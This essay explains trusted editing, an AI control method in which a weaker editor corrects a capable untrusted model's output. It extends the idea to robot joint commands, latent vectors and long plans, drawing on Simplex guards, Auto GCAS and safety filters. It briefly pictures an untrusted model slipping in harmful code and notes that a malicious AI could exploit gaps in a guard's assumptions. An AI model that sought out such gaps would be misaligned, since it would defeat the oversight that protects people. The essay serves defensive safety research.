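# Trusted editing of robot controls, latent commands and long plans

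## What trusted editing is, and three kinds of output it was not designed for

Trusted editing is a way to get work from a capable AI model that might cause harm. A weaker model changes the suspicious parts of the capable model's output before that output takes effect. The capable model is called the *untrusted model* because its users cannot rule out that it will cause harm, by mistake or on purpose. The weaker one is the *trusted model*, or editor. Users trust it not to cause harm deliberately, but they still expect it to make mistakes. A simpler program can also serve as the editor. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique as part of a wider effort to keep AI systems safe even when a model tries to subvert the safeguards around it.

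Suppose an untrusted model writes a program that sorts a company's invoices, and one line of the program sends copies to an unknown address. The editor deletes that line and keeps the rest. The company then has a sorting program that the weaker model might not have been able to write.

Trusted editing was developed for text and code. Capable models now also control robots, and their output may then be a stream of numbers, a vector that no person can read, or a long series of steps given without reasons.

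### Editing, blocking, replacing and asking again

An *edit* changes part of an output and keeps the rest. Blocking stops the output, so the company in the example gets no program. Replacing substitutes something safer for the whole output, such as a program that the trusted model wrote alone. In robotics, the replacement is often a *fallback*, an action or controller that engineers know to be safe. Asking again returns the task to the untrusted model, and its new output is as doubtful as the first.

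Computer security researchers made similar distinctions long before language models. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that check an untrusted program's actions one at a time before they reach the machine. The simplest monitor can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. The extra abilities matter for a rule such as "release every resource within ten steps of acquiring it". If the program hasn't released a resource by the tenth step, a monitor that can insert actions can release it and let the program continue, while a monitor that can only halt would have to stop the program.

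Editing also tends to change less of the output than asking a model to try again. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two on code with security flaws. On one benchmark, correcting the vulnerable region directly changed a median of 12 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while prompting a model again changed 113. The figures come from two different kinds of language model, so editing may not explain the whole difference.

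However, a smaller change is not always a better repair. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) compares two ways for language models to repair programs they had got wrong, with sixteen tries for each method. In the first, the model rewrote only the lines that failing tests pointed to. In the second, it started again from the original problem without seeing the failed program. On the 177 programs where the tests could point to a suspect passage, 10.1% of the fresh attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% of the targeted edits. In nearly half of the targeted edits, the model reproduced exactly the code that had been removed. The surrounding code may have led it to the same answer, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

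That result matters less for trusted editing than it first appears to, because Jha's fresh attempts came from the same model that had failed, and nobody suspected that model of bad intent. When intent is in doubt, a second answer from the untrusted model is no more trustworthy than the first, and a fresh answer from the trusted model loses the skill that was the reason for using the untrusted one. But the result does show that an editor can look at the right place and still fail to improve it.

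### Why text and code suit an editor

An editor can work on text by the paragraph, sentence, line or token, and existing systems work at several of these sizes. In *Stream Aligner* (2025), a separate model corrects an upstream model's answer one sentence at a time, and each corrected sentence becomes part of the context for the next. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) describes a finer method for summaries that no longer match their sources. One component scores every token, the system blanks out the doubtful spans, and a repair model fills only the blanks. A user can see which spans the system chose.

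Both models also read text the same way. The programming language gives a line of Python one meaning, regardless of which model wrote it. The trusted model may not understand why the stronger model chose a certain algorithm, but it can still read an instruction to delete a folder.

The editor can often change one part and leave the others alone. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, built 400 repair tasks by planting small bugs in working programs, so that the smallest repair was known in advance. For half of the tasks it was a single token, and it never touched more than two lines. Those repairs are small because the researchers made the bugs small, and real faults can spread further. Still, the design lets them measure how much an editor overdoes its work. If *C* is the broken program, *G* the known minimal repair and *M* the model's repair, the excess is

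*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

where *d* counts the tokens one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. An excess above zero means that the model changed more than the bug required.

Most models changed far more. One planted bug needed only a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly raised the share of working repairs. More capable models did not reliably make smaller edits. Within one family of models, counting only repairs that worked, the excess rose from 0.108 for a model with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 for one with 32 billion. This is mildly good news for trusted editing, since a weaker editor does not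 necessarily make more unnecessary changes. However, an editor can still discard much of the stronger model's code while leaving the program working.

Finally, people can test code before they use it. A program does nothing until someone runs it, and the editor can run it first where it can do no damage. This protection depends on the tests, which are imperfect even for code. Of the 488 failing programs in Jha's study, 212 passed every test that an ordinary user would have had and failed only hidden ones. Those failures were unintentional, and there is no reason to expect tests to catch deliberate harm more readily.

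### Helix 02, a robot that produces all three difficult outputs

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, presented Helix 02 in January 2026. It is a *vision-language-action (VLA) model*, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three neural networks. A slow model, System 2, interprets the scene and the instruction and outputs what the company calls latent goals. A faster network, System 1, turns those goals and the robot's sensor readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0 then drives the actuators 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

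Figure says that its robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute demonstration, performing 61 actions with no human help, and that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure published no error rates and did not disclose how many attempts the footage took, that the dishes were plastic, and that nobody outside the company knows how the robot would perform in a different kitchen. For editing, the design matters more than the success rate, because each layer's output lacks at least one of the properties that make text easy to edit.

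A **continuous control** is an action given as real numbers, such as joint targets, speeds or forces, and sent many times a second. At 200 Hz, an editor has five milliseconds for each set of joint targets, and a four-minute run contains 48,000 sets. The editor can read the numbers, but whether they are dangerous depends on the robot's surroundings. An elbow angle that is harmless in an empty room could hurt a child standing beside the robot.

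An editor also can't safely treat one joint as a separate part. Figure says the arms and legs constrain each other continuously, because lifting something changes the robot's balance and stepping forward changes its reach. An editor that slows one arm therefore also changes the load on the legs. System 0, itself a learned network, then turns the corrected target into actuator commands. An engineer could have read the old C++ to see how it handled an unusual command, but can't read a learned network that way. An editor could instead change the actuator commands after System 0, but it would have only one millisecond to do so.

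Robot commands are also more sensitive to delay than text. An editor can usually hold back a text answer for a few seconds without harm, but a joint target that arrives late produces a different movement. Ligatti and colleagues define a strict standard, *precise enforcement*, under which a monitor must output each action of a valid sequence before it considers the next one. They recommend it where any delay would change the meaning of what the program does. They also warn that a monitor may be unable to finish its computation in a real-time window, or unable to produce the data that the right action requires. A weak editor may be unable to produce that data even when it has enough time. For example, it may detect that a robot hand is closing too hard on a glass but be unable to work out what grip would hold it. Control engineers have built *safety filters*, which check each proposed action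 and change it when it would lead to failure, and these run fast enough for many machines.

**Latent commands.** A *latent command* is a vector (a list of numbers) that one network passes to another as an instruction. It has no fixed meaning in words. According to Figure, the earlier, upper-body version of its *Helix* system used a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, running seven to nine times a second, to compress everything relevant to the task into a single vector. A policy with 80 million parameters read the vector and moved the robot's upper body. Figure trained the two networks together. It compared the robot's predicted actions with recorded human demonstrations and used the error to adjust the small network and then, through the vector, the large one.

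That procedure does not require any entry of the vector to stand for an object, a place or a verb. The vector means whatever the small network has learned to do with it. An outside editor was not part of the training, so it has not learned how the vector encodes a command. It cannot identify where one part of the command ends and another begins, and changing some of the numbers may produce a vector that the receiving network has never processed.

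The slow model in Helix 02 started out as a model of images and language, which gives some reason to hope that its vectors are still connected to words. The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Figure instead trained Helix 02's successor, Helix 2.5, from random weights on recordings of human behaviour. If later robots are trained the same way, an editor will have less reason to expect anything like language inside them.

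**Opaque plans.** An *opaque plan* is a long sequence of steps given without the reasons or subgoals behind them. An editor can usually tell the steps apart and say what each one does, but not how they depend on each other. During the dishwasher run, the robot shuts a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot because its hands are full. Out of context, a heavy machine swinging its hip into the furniture looks like a fault, and an editor might well remove the step. The drawer would then stay open, and an action half a minute later may fail or do damage because of it.

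Helix 02 fits this category only loosely. Its 61 actions unfold as the robot works, and Figure does not describe a complete plan that someone could inspect beforehand. Other planning systems output the whole sequence at once, which gives an editor more time to review the actions but no more explanation of them.

### Safety and usefulness

Two measures show how well an editor does its job. *Safety* is the share of runs without harm. *Usefulness* is the share of the untrusted model's task performance that remains after editing:

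safety = runs without harm ÷ all runs

usefulness = task performance with the editor ÷ task performance without it

A robot without an editor might complete 80 of 100 tasks and cause harm in 10 of the 100 runs. With an editor, it might complete 60 and cause harm in two. Safety would rise from 90% to 98%, and usefulness would be 60 ÷ 80, or 75%.

An editor trades one measure against the other because it cannot perfectly tell harmful parts from harmless ones. Acting on weaker evidence catches more harm but also spoils more good work. A better editor catches more harm for the same amount of good work spoiled. Ligatti and colleagues set out two similar principles earlier. *Soundness* requires that everything the monitor lets out obeys the policy, and *transparency* requires that the monitor preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed it. They note that a monitor that always outputs nothing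 can enforce any policy, though seldom usefully. Both principles are all-or-nothing, however, and transparency does not account for saving the good part of a bad run. Usefulness does include this, and it is the main reason to edit a run rather than block it.

The trivial solution of doing nothing is also less safe for a robot than for a program, which breaks no rules by staying idle. A humanoid that stops mid-stride with a stack of plates may fall over. Blocking can therefore be risky, which strengthens the case for editing if the editor can find a better movement.

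Published robot results seldom report safety and usefulness separately. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of whole tasks in homes it had never entered, a company figure without independent peer review. Under the test rules that 华尔街见闻 describes, a single safety intervention by a person made the whole trial a failure. A badly made bed and a near-accident therefore count the same, so the 56% figure does not show how often the robot was dangerous. It can serve as a baseline for usefulness. If the robot still completed 42% of the tasks with an editor in place, it would have kept three quarters of its performance.

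Applying trusted editing to outputs other than text thus raises two questions. Can a weaker editor still find and change the harmful part of a stream of continuous controls, a latent command or an opaque plan? Where it can, how much safety and usefulness does it lose compared with editing text? Most of the evidence comes from control engineers, roboticists and planning researchers who were working on other problems.

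## Why a weaker system can sometimes correct a stronger one

Long before language models, engineers faced a similar problem with control software that performed well but was too complex for anyone to show that it would always behave safely. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a solution in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In his *Simplex architecture*, a simple, verified controller guards a complex, unverified one. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. The argument for this design is that preventing failure is a smaller task than performing well. This argument is also the best reason to think that trusted editing could work outside text.

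### Preventing failure and performing well

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, always sorts a list correctly. They also have a much faster program that they can't verify. The fast program runs first, but it has to meet a deadline and may only rearrange the items, not add, delete or alter any. A simple routine then checks the order in one pass. If the fast program is late or the check fails, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct no matter what did the fast sorting, which Sha points out could even be a person.

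Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list. An engineer may be unable to tell whether a particular rudder command is the right one. In Sha's solution, a guard checks only whether the aircraft would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. The guard rejects the command if the aircraft might not be recoverable and otherwise allows it, even if a better one exists. The guard therefore doesn't have to be able to fly the aircraft well.

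The guard still has to be reliable, and Sha's 2001 article includes a small model of why simplicity helps. As Foo, in slides also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, presents it, the probability that a program works without failure for a time *t* is

*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* the effort spent on developing it and *k* a constant. Take *kt* = 1. A program of complexity 1 that took 10 units of effort then has a reliability of about 90%. If three teams share the same effort and build three versions that vote, each version has a reliability of only 74%, and the majority is right 83% of the time, even if their faults are independent. A component one tenth as complex reaches 97% with a third of the effort. The numbers are only illustrative, and real software need not follow this curve. But they show why Sha preferred one small, dependable core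 to several complex programs that check each other.

The comparison with trusted editing is also weakest here. Sha's guard is less capable than the controller it monitors, but engineers have verified the guard. A trusted language model is less capable than the system it corrects, but it is still far too complex to verify. Users trust it not to cause harm deliberately, but they don't trust it to avoid mistakes. Sha's argument therefore applies best when the editor is a simple program, or when a simple program checks what the trusted model does.

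The Boeing 777 airliner already uses this principle. It has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which by 2008 had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable.

### The monitor, the switch and the backup controller

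A Simplex system adds three parts to the untrusted controller. A *monitor* predicts where a proposed command would lead, a *backup controller* can bring the machine to safety, and a *switch* selects which controller's command reaches the machine.

The monitor can't simply wait until the machine is about to enter the failure set, because a moving machine takes time to stop. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car heading for a wall. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles per hour, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. They therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state outside the failure set, from the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the machine can stay out of the failure set for good. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed towards it and *a* the strongest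 possible braking, the car is in the safe set when

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a controller takes over 30 metres from a wall, it can still stop the car in time, but at 20 metres a crash is inevitable whichever controller takes over.

The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
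2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach after carrying out this command for one time step.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

In the car, the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The switch accepts only commands that leave enough room for this, so the car always has room to brake at the next step and every step after it. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands. Hobbs and colleagues note that the guard is therefore no harder to verify when that controller is more complex, and that engineers don't need to verify the guard again when they change the controller. A large gap in ability between the guard and the controller is not a problem in itself.

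Within a single time step, Simplex replaces the whole command. Over a run, it works more like an edit, because it keeps the untrusted controller's other commands. Designers must decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. If the switch happens as soon as the danger has passed, the system may alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. Some systems therefore keep the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Others, instead of switching, make the smallest change to the command that keeps it safe, a method known as projection.

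Finding the safe set is often the hardest part. The formula for the car fits on one line, but the methods for computing such sets scale badly to machines with many moving parts. Engineers then use a smaller set that they can prove safe, so the guard interrupts the untrusted controller more often than necessary.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the planner

Sha's design also requires a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that no direct method exists for building such a controller when the machine's dynamics are nonlinear. Their version drops the requirement, so the backup controller can be a neural network and can make mistakes.

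In each time step, the untrusted controller proposes a command. The backup controller then produces a short plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe. For a car, the plan might be to steer to the side of the road and stop. A trusted checker simulates the plan, which passes if the machine could follow it and then repeat the last command forever without entering the failure set. If the plan passes, the checker stores it and the machine carries out the proposed command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the plan already stored.

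Mehmood and colleagues prove that this is safe whatever the two controllers output. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan, so there is always one to follow. A checker that rejected every new plan would be just as safe, so they also prove when the untrusted controller keeps full control. It does if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

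In a model of 15 F-16 fighters that all cross the same circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks flew them directly. With the checker in place, aircraft flown by the same kind of imperfect networks stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and fell into a pattern like a roundabout.

A trusted editor only has to recognise a safe plan, which may be much easier than producing one. Even the untrusted model could supply the plan. The checker must still be correct and have an accurate model of the machine.

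### Auto GCAS, a guard that overrides fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the Simplex idea to a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

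Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path, plus a margin, touches the ground, the system takes over. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot is a far better flier than this program, which can't navigate, fight or land.

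Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated and probably several years old, since Lockheed Martin's page still describes 2020 as the future. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes the fourth rescue, in May 2016, which is the latest one dated in an Air Force account. It also reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. The rescues are good evidence that a simple guard can save a skilled operator, but the counts leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary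 recoveries.

The designers worried a great deal about needless recoveries. They ranked their three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) states that preventing nuisance warnings has priority over recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because fighter pilots fly low and close together on purpose, and they can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off, leaving them with no protection.

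To find out when a recovery is needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery is acceptable if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

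The same order would not suit every machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening the doors for no reason. An editor for a household robot falls between the two. If it stops the robot needlessly ten times a day, the owner may disable the editor, but a missed danger could injure someone.

### Four premises

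The argument from Simplex to trusted editing depends on four premises. Engineers must be able to define the harm as a failure set. The guard must be able to predict whether an action would lead into that set. A safe fallback must exist, and there must be enough time to use it.

Writing down the harm is easy for Auto GCAS, because the ground is on a map. Many other harms have no such description. Hobbs and colleagues say that even for ordinary machines, engineers can rarely capture the whole situation in one list of numbers and define exactly which values are allowed. Auto GCAS itself needed extra rules to keep it from pulling up during landings or while refuelling in the air. One alternative is a cruder boundary that errs on the side of caution. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put a Simplex guard around neural networks that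 controlled a small rover. They used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to obstacles, rather than trying to write equations for every danger it might meet. Such an envelope also blocks some harmless movements, and it doesn't prevent harm unrelated to speed or distance. This approach therefore works for collisions but not for most other harms.

The guard's predictions can also be wrong, because real machines seldom behave exactly like their models and small errors grow the further ahead the guard looks. Damage makes this worse. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. Their version adds a more robust backup controller and a monitor for uncertainty. Engineers can also have the guard check every state the machine might reach, given a known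 limit on the error, instead of a single predicted path. The guard doesn't have to predict the untrusted controller's long-term behaviour, only the effect of one command and then the path of the backup, which is usually much simpler. These measures work well if engineers know roughly how wrong their model can be, but otherwise the proof no longer applies to the real machine.

The third premise is doubtful for machines that can't safely stop, such as an aeroplane in flight. Engineers have found other safe fallbacks, such as circling for an aeroplane or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. A guard also needs a way to safety only from the states it allows the machine to enter, and it can block the rest. This reply is convincing, but the guard may forbid much of what the machine could do, making it much less useful. Several dangers at once are harder to handle. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft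 that is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace. A guard that deals with the ground first may save the aircraft but still let it leave that airspace.

The remaining problem is time, because simulating a plan can take longer than the machine can wait. Computers on aircraft are often slow because they must be light and withstand vibration. Engineers can do part of the work in advance by computing the safe set. In Black-Box Simplex, the machine follows the stored plan whenever a check runs late. This keeps the machine safe when the editor is slow, but it makes the untrusted controller less useful, and if the check is always late, that controller never gets to act.

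### Error and intent

Most of these systems guard against accidental failures rather than deliberate harm. Sha wanted to contain software faults, and Auto GCAS protects pilots who have fainted or lost track of the ground. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot override it, which is reasonable for someone who wants to survive, but it would make no sense to give an untrusted model the same override.

The proofs do not depend on motives. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that delivers morphine when the patient presses a button. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it, whatever the reason. Likewise, the safety theorem of Black-Box Simplex covers malicious commands as well as mistaken ones. But it holds only if the failure set is complete, the model of the machine is accurate and nobody tampers with the checker. An AI model that intends harm could look for gaps in these assumptions,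 which an accident would hit only by chance.

Engineers can at least protect the guard by isolating it from the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural networks and the safety functions in two separate virtual machines on the same computer, so that an attack on one should not spread to the other. They tested the guard on the rover and on a pendulum that falls over without constant correction, but only against faults in the learned controller, not against a controller that was trying to defeat it.

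### A joint command, a latent vector and a 60-step plan

For a joint command in Helix 02, engineers can define collisions and falls as failure states and use mechanics to predict fairly well where an arm will be a few milliseconds from now. A safe fallback is harder to find when the robot is mid-stride, and there is very little time to use one. The most doubtful premise is that this list of failures is complete, since a robot may move its joints safely while bringing someone the wrong medicine.

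The main problem with a latent vector is predicting what it will lead to. The harmful states of the world are the same as before, but an editor that can't read the vector can't tell whether it leads to one of them. The editor does have more time, because these vectors come from the slower network. It could use that time to run a copy of the receiving network and see the resulting joint targets. But the later targets also depend on sensor readings that the robot hasn't taken yet, so the copy would show only the next moment of the movement. In practice, the editor would again be checking joint commands rather than the vector.

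If an editor receives a 60-step plan before the robot starts, it has plenty of time to check the plan, and the simplest fallback is not to begin. But the editor may still mispredict what the plan will do, because errors add up over many steps. If it predicts the effect of each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 60 right only about 55% of the time. Once the robot has started, stopping is also less sure to be safe, since stopping after step 30 could leave a pan of oil on a hot stove.

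## Editing continuous controls when the harm can be specified

When engineers can write a harm down as a failure set, they can also say exactly what an ideal editor of robot commands would do. Such an editor is a safety filter, which in mathematical terms is a function *F*. It takes the state *s* of the robot and its surroundings, together with the action *a* that the untrusted model proposes, and returns the action that the robot carries out:

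executed action = *F*(*s*, *a*)

The Simplex switch is one such function. Other filters can return a command between the proposal and the fallback, so they can keep part of a single proposed command.

### The perfect filter

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a method for training humanoid robots to keep clear of people, define a perfect filter by two conditions. Let *K* be the safe set, the states from which the robot can still avoid failure for ever, and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. For every state in *K* and every proposed action:

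- *f*(*s*, *F*(*s*, *a*)) is in *K*, so the executed action is always safe.
- If *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *K*, then *F*(*s*, *a*) = *a*, so the filter leaves every safe action unchanged.

These are Ligatti's soundness and transparency, applied to single actions.

To find *K*, engineers start from a safety margin *h*(*s*), a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. They then ask for the worst margin that the robot will ever reach if it acts as well as possible from now on:

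*V*(*s*) = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of the lowest *h* at any future moment

*K* contains every state where *V*(*s*) is at least zero. It is the largest set that a filter can safely use, because the robot will eventually fail from any state outside it, whatever it does. A filter can also use a smaller set if some action always keeps the robot inside, but it will intervene more often. For the car that needed 25 metres to stop, a cautious engineer might assume braking of 5 metres per second squared instead of 8. The filter would then require 40 metres and intervene 15 metres too early.

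The most general method for computing *K*, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, takes exponentially longer as the number of state variables grows. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that this makes it infeasible beyond four variables. With ten values per variable, a grid over four variables has 10,000 cells. The humanoid in FAITH has 29 joints, each with an angle and a speed. A grid over those 58 variables would have 10^58 cells.

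Even a perfect filter can reduce how well the untrusted model performs. Zhang and colleagues apply an earlier theorem to show that the best policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) under a perfect filter gets as much reward as the best policy that is safe without a filter. But that policy has to be trained with the filter in place. A filter added to a finished policy makes the smallest change that keeps each action safe, which may be a poor choice over a whole task. If a vase stands between a robot and a cup, the nearest safe action to "move forward" may be to stand still, and a robot with a finished policy never learns to go round. In a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues' system got an average reward of 19.2 when its policy was trained through the filter and 9.0 when it was not. A similar loss is likely whenever an untrusted model is filtered but can't be retrained.

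### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose a robot *d* metres from a person may approach at no more than 2*d* metres per second. At 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.6 metres per second. The robot can move at up to 1 metre per second in either direction, and negative speeds mean it backs away. What should the filter do when the untrusted model outputs a speed of 1 metre per second?

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on robots that learn with hard safety guarantees and sorted them by how each method changes an action.

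In *replacement*, the filter tests the proposed action and, if the action fails, substitutes one known to be safe. The substitute may come from a fallback controller, or the filter may pick a safe action at random. The substitute need not resemble the proposed action. In the example, the fallback is to stop.

*Projection* returns the safe action closest to the proposal:

executed action = the safe action *a*′ that minimises the distance between *a* and *a*′

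This is the method that comes closest to editing, because it keeps as much of the command as the safety rule allows.

*Masking* prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action. When a policy picks from a short list, the mask sets the probability of every unsafe option to zero. For continuous controls, Krasowski and colleagues proposed shrinking the range of actions to fit inside the safe range. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. In the example, the safe speeds run from −1.0 to 0.6, but the largest safe range centred on zero is −0.6 to 0.6, so every request is multiplied by 0.6.

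| Method | Request 1.0 | Request 0.4 | Request −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by stopping | 0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Projection | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.6 |

All three keep the robot within the limit. Replacement cancels the approach entirely, although a slower approach would have been safe. Masking slows a request that was already safe and also keeps the robot from backing away at full speed. Replacement and projection both meet the definition of a perfect filter if their test is exact, because the definition doesn't specify what should happen to an unsafe action. Projection is more useful only if a command close to the original is also close to it in value.

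In the 2022 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone at a fixed point. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. The filtered learners never broke the safety rule, while unfiltered learners still did so after their performance had levelled off. In the drone task, replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened less often than the other methods. The researchers criticised projection because it puts the robot at the edge of what is safe, leaving few safe actions for the next step, and because small rounding errors can leave the computer with no solution.

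These results are now mainly of historical interest. The drone had six state variables and two controls, far fewer than a humanoid, and the researchers warned that the ranking might differ on more complex tasks. They also measured how well a new policy learns with each filter in place. Picking a random safe action can help such a policy explore, but it seems an odd way to correct a model already trained for its task. The objection to choosing actions at the edge of the safe set still applies to trained models, and a designer can address it by projecting to a point slightly inside the set.

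A more recent method mixes the proposal with a safe action. In Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, whose authors include Lui Sha, the executed action is

(1 − *λ*) × proposed action + *λ* × safe action

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. The robot slows gradually instead of switching at the last moment. If the safe action is to stop and *λ* is 0.4, a request for 1.0 becomes 0.6, but a request for 0.4 also falls to 0.24. Smoothness therefore costs some permissiveness, as it does with masking.

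### Control barrier functions

The speed limit of 2*d* is an example of a *control barrier function*, one of the commonest ways to do projection. The function is a safety margin *h*, and the filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The constant *α* sets how cautious the filter is. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero. A margin that obeys this condition satisfies

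*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) e^(−*αt*)

so it never falls below zero if it starts above it.

For the robot and the person, let the margin be the distance, *h* = *d*. A robot approaching at speed *v* reduces the distance at that same speed, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. The condition becomes −*v* ≥ −*αd*, or *v* ≤ *αd*. With *α* = 2 per second, this is the limit of 2*d*. The filter then solves a small problem at every step:

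minimise (*v* − *v*_proposed)² subject to *v* ≤ 2*d*

The edited speed is the smaller of the proposed speed and the limit. At 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.6 metres per second, so a request for 1.0 becomes 0.6 and a request for 0.4 passes unchanged.

If the untrusted model keeps requesting 1.0, the robot is 11 centimetres from the person after half a second and 4 centimetres after one second. It never touches the person, but few people would consider so small a gap safe. An engineer who wants to keep the robot at least 20 centimetres from the person can use *h* = *d* − 0.2, which lowers the speed limit at a distance of 0.3 metres to 0.2 metres per second.

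The method extends to a robot with many joints. For most machines, the rate at which the margin changes depends on the action in a simple way, d*h*/d*t* = ∇*h*(*s*) · (*m*(*s*) + *b*(*s*)*a*). Here *m* describes how the state would change without any command, *b* describes the effect of the command, and ∇*h* shows how each part of the state affects the margin. The filter solves

minimise ‖*a* − *a*_proposed‖² subject to ∇*h*(*s*) · (*m*(*s*) + *b*(*s*)*a*) ≥ −*αh*(*s*)

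with one such condition for each obstacle. Because each condition is linear in *a*, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. The filter needs no knowledge of the robot's task.

The hard part is finding a margin that accounts for the machine's limits. The rule *v* ≤ 2*d* assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A heavy robot moving at 0.6 metres per second that can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared needs 36 centimetres to stop. At 30 centimetres from a person, it satisfies the rule but still hits them. Zhang and colleagues saw this problem clearly when they tested a barrier function that ignored acceleration limits on a simulated vehicle moving along a line. With *α* = 0.5, 99.95% of runs were safe, but none were safe with *α* = 3.

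The filter must also account for the person's movement. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the condition becomes *v* ≤ 2*d* − 1. At 0.3 metres, the robot must back away at 0.4 metres per second or faster, whereas a filter that assumed the person was stationary would have let it move forward. If a wall behind the robot prevents it from backing away, no action satisfies the condition and the minimisation has no solution. The designer must decide what the filter does in that case, such as stopping the robot or choosing the action it predicts will do the least harm.

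### SEditor, an editor that learns what to correct

Writing a good margin takes expert work for each machine. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, trained a neural network to make the corrections instead. Their system, SEditor, has two policies. A *utility maximiser* proposes an action *â* with no regard for safety. A *safety editor* sees the situation and the proposal, and outputs a correction Δ*a*. If every control runs from −*A* to *A*, the executed action is

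*a* = *â* + 2Δ*a*, cut off at −*A* and *A*

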